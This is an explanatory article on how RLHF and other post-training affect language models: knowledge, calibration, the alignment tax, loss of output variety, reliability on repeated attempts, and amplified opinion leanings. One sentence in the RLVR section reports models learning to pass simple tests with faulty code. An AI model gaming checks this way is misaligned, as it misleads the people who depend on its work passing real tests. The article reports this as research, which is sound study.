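Multiple-choice exams are scored against an answer key rather than by human preference, so they can help show whether RLHF adds knowledge. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4's scores before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and academic exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and scores on single exams moved in both directions. Free-response questions are harder to compare, because a base model that doesn't reliably follow instructions can write a poor essay on a subject even if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it correctly.

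RLHF probably adds so few facts because the rankings contain little information. A labeler who ranks nine answers picks one of 362,880 possible orders, which is at most 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,000 of InstructGPT's ranked prompts had nine answers, the rankings would hold at most 76 kilobytes, while a trillion tokens of pre-training text take up several terabytes. The answers also contained little new information, because they came from OpenAI's own models.

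No later study seems to repeat the exam comparison on a leading model. The closest may be *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which estimates how well post-trained models can do for a given amount of pre-training compute. Base models come close to that level on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, but fall well short of it on competition mathematics and on following precise instructions. That gap reflects all of post-training, of which RLHF is only one part.

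### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

RLHF did not change GPT-4's exam scores, but post-training made its confidence less reliable. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. On multiple-choice questions, the base version of GPT-4 was close to well calibrated, and the post-trained version was much further off. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites this result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

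In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the instruction-tuned model were both better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO.

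Their explanation starts from the training loss. If a base model is 70% confident in its top answers to a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could predict text better by making those answers less likely. Next-token training tends to find such easy improvements. Instruction tuning uses the same loss and so applies the same pressure, but training for reward doesn't. If a model gives its top answer 70% of the time, the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher than the rest, and β is 0.5, the ideal policy gives it about 95% of the time, though the model may still be right on only 70% of the questions.

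Poor calibration also has causes other than preference training. In the same experiments, base models became underconfident in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

Some of the lost information can be recovered. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from a base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version. A linear projection gave the best results of the methods compared on Olmo 2 models saved after instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR.

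### The alignment tax

RLHF can also make a model worse at tasks that nobody meant to change. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax". After reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, their models scored below GPT-3 on four public tests:

- SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage
- DROP, which asks questions about a passage that often need counting or arithmetic
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text
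- a French-to-English translation test from 2015

Their remedy was the next-token training mentioned in the first section, which adds one term, weighted by γ, to the objective:

γ · E[log π(x)], averaged over texts x from the pre-training data

The term grows when the policy gives ordinary text a higher probability. For example, if the probability of one token in a French news story falls from 0.5 to 0.25, that token contributes 0.69γ less to the term. Setting γ to zero gives plain PPO. The version with the extra term is called PPO-ptx, and this is normally what "InstructGPT" refers to in the paper.

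PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on every dataset and scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. On the prompts that customers sent, labelers liked its answers about as much as those from plain PPO.

Using a larger KL penalty, which seemed simpler, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. Measuring the distance from GPT-3 instead of the instruction-tuned model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the penalty depends only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts. If few customers ask for translations, the policy can get worse at translating without increasing the penalty much. Pre-training text, by contrast, covers a far wider range of language.

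The problem can return when the prompts don't match a model's other tasks well, as Amazon's Rufus-Air team found with its unfiltered prompts.

### Less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, looked for a different drawback. They trained two base models to summarize and follow instructions, then compared instruction tuning, RLHF and best-of-n on how well each handled inputs unlike its training data and how much its outputs varied. RLHF handled these inputs better than instruction tuning, especially when they were very unfamiliar, but its outputs were much less varied. Variety fell both among several answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts.

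Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss stage by stage in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and used another model to estimate how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a share of the base model's variety. The RL-Zero models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

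| Model | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Instruction tuning therefore removed more variety than preference training did. Karouzos and colleagues connect this with the training data, since Think learned from the written reasoning of just two models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Think had little variety left for DPO to remove. The two rows aren't independent, because the Instruct model started from the instruction-tuned Think model and recovered some variety before DPO.

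The finished models' answers used at least as many different words as the base model's, but were more alike in meaning. Across all tasks, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 from a finished model to about 1.8.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. For stories, an AI judge preferred the finished models' work to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although variety had fallen by 63%. If a class of thirty makes the same request, each student gets a better story, but the stories resemble each other.

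Developers can recover some variety with further training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the reward model's score. Its models gave more varied answers than ordinary RLHF models, and GPT-4 rated them higher on MT-Bench. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers were too varied to begin with, and that extra fine-tuning could raise or lower variety toward a chosen target.

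### New abilities or more reliable ones

In the idealized form of RLHF, training only reweights answers that the starting model could already write. That alone doesn't show that RLHF can't create abilities, because the reweighting can be enormous. Suppose the starting model writes a certain answer once in a billion attempts. With β at 0.1, a reward 2.1 points higher than the other answers' is enough for the ideal policy to write it half the time. In practice, what training can bring out depends on how often the model already succeeds, because PPO has to sample an answer before it can reward it. It would probably never sample this one.

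Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

coverage (at least one of k attempts succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

consistency (all k attempts succeed) = p^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, almost the same as a model that succeeds 90% of the time. But the 90% model has a 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts, while the 10% model has almost no chance. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, it should raise consistency (the chance that every attempt succeeds) and leave coverage (the chance that at least one succeeds) about the same over many attempts.

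Most of the evidence comes from RLVR, where a program can count successes. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models solved more problems than their RLVR-trained versions when both had many attempts. Karouzos and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 models on grade-school mathematics, and every model, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the base model solved 56% and Think solved 93%.

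Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, describe RLVR as compressing success over many attempts into success on the first. GRPO, the usual algorithm, gets no training signal from a problem unless at least one sampled answer is correct. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that coverage at large k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) was a much better predictor of the result of reinforcement learning than the single-attempt score was.

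By contrast, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that post-training expanded what the smallest models it tested (3 to 4 billion parameters) could solve. It taught them basic skills they had lacked, such as formatting tool calls correctly. Among the largest models, the base versions overtook the post-trained ones in coverage given enough attempts, but their consistency fell to nearly zero.

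*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports similar results for larger models fixing software bugs. The base version of one Qwen model, which had no post-training, often edited and tested the code. It was weak at recovering from failed attempts and finishing the job, which post-trained models did more reliably. The base and post-trained models used different supporting software, so the comparison can't show how much post-training contributed.

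These results suggest that post-training mostly makes large models more reliable and can add missing skills to small ones. There is much less evidence on preference training alone. GPT-4's exam scores suggest that RLHF added no knowledge, while Olmo 3's lead after DPO lasted through 32 attempts, which may be too few to settle the question. Nobody can run the same test on stories or advice because there is no agreed way to count a success.

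### How the work was divided

DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, showed how much RLVR could improve performance in mathematics and code, and other developers adopted its approach. Kang and colleagues describe the usual training recipe as Tülu 3's, except that DPO, which adjusts more subjective behavior, is optional.

For mathematics and code, a program that checks answers has clear advantages over a reward model. It uses almost no compute per answer, and it doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from old training data. The Olmo 3 team could therefore leave out the KL penalty in its final stage. A program can still accept wrong answers if it checks too little, as when models learned to pass two simple tests with faulty code.

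This order makes variety more important. GRPO learns nothing when a model gives the same wrong answer 16 times. Kang and colleagues found that repeating the same instruction-tuning examples up to eight times, rather than twice, produced better scores before RLVR but worse scores after it. In one set of experiments, the score after instruction tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final results.

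Preference data is still used to train what a program can't check, such as tone, clarity, storytelling and what to say when people disagree. When a model starts to favor one side of a disagreement, the mistake is hard to notice because there is no answer key.

### How training order shapes a model's opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how different orders of training affect a model's opinions. They used American survey questions on which two groups' majorities disagree, including 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans. For each pair of groups they built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer ran from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, along five paths. The measure was:

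agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

If 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 85 questions and the Republican answer to 15, its agreement with Democrats is 0.85. Training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

All five paths amplified it on questions the training data covered. The researchers also took models that already favored one party and varied the opinions in the last stage to see whether more training could bring the models back to 0.5.

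| Path | Amplification | Returning a one-sided model to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | Stronger | A second round works with a roughly balanced mix |
| Instruction tuning, DPO | Stronger | Needs a clear majority of opposing opinions if the lean is extreme |
| Instruction tuning, GRPO | Weaker | Similar to DPO, but fails in the most extreme case |
| Instruction tuning, DPO, GRPO | Weakest | Impossible from some starting points; keeps most of the original lean |
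| Instruction tuning, GRPO, DPO | Stronger | Impossible from some starting points |

The training paths that amplified least were therefore not the easiest to correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident in its answers that they vary little, leaving a later GRPO stage with little effect, which would explain why the order matters. Letting the model reason before answering brought its rate of agreement close to the proportion in the data, though it still picked up the data's leaning.

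A model's training history also affected how easily a prompt could change its answers. Among models trained in two stages, a prompt designed to override their views changed 58% of answers from models that were neutral in both stages, but only 2% from models that leaned Republican in both. Smaller models trained on the outputs of one-sided models also picked up their lean, even when the training data contained no opinion questions. These experiments used multiple-choice answers and far more opinion data than an ordinary training mix, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size in commercial models.

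A model's lean toward one view matters less if users can get another by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one end of six cultural scales, such as individualism versus collectivism. As training went on, the models chose the favored side by default and got worse at taking the other side when told to. This happened with instruction tuning, DPO and RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty strengthened the effect in both DPO and RLHF.

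Most of the failures happened because the models had stopped recognizing which answer matched the view they were asked to take. Only a small share came from outright refusal to give that answer. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default opinions mostly unchanged.

Dierking and colleagues also changed the RLHF objective so that a developer can set how often each view should appear. For example, a developer might want half the answers about moving a parent into a nursing home to put family duty first and the other half to put the user's independence first. The ideal policy stays close to that split and still favors the higher-scoring answers on each side. In their tests, the method raised the reward on one scale while moving the mix of opinions on another scale closer to its target. Somebody still has to choose the target, because knowing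 which answers people preferred doesn't determine how often each view should appear.
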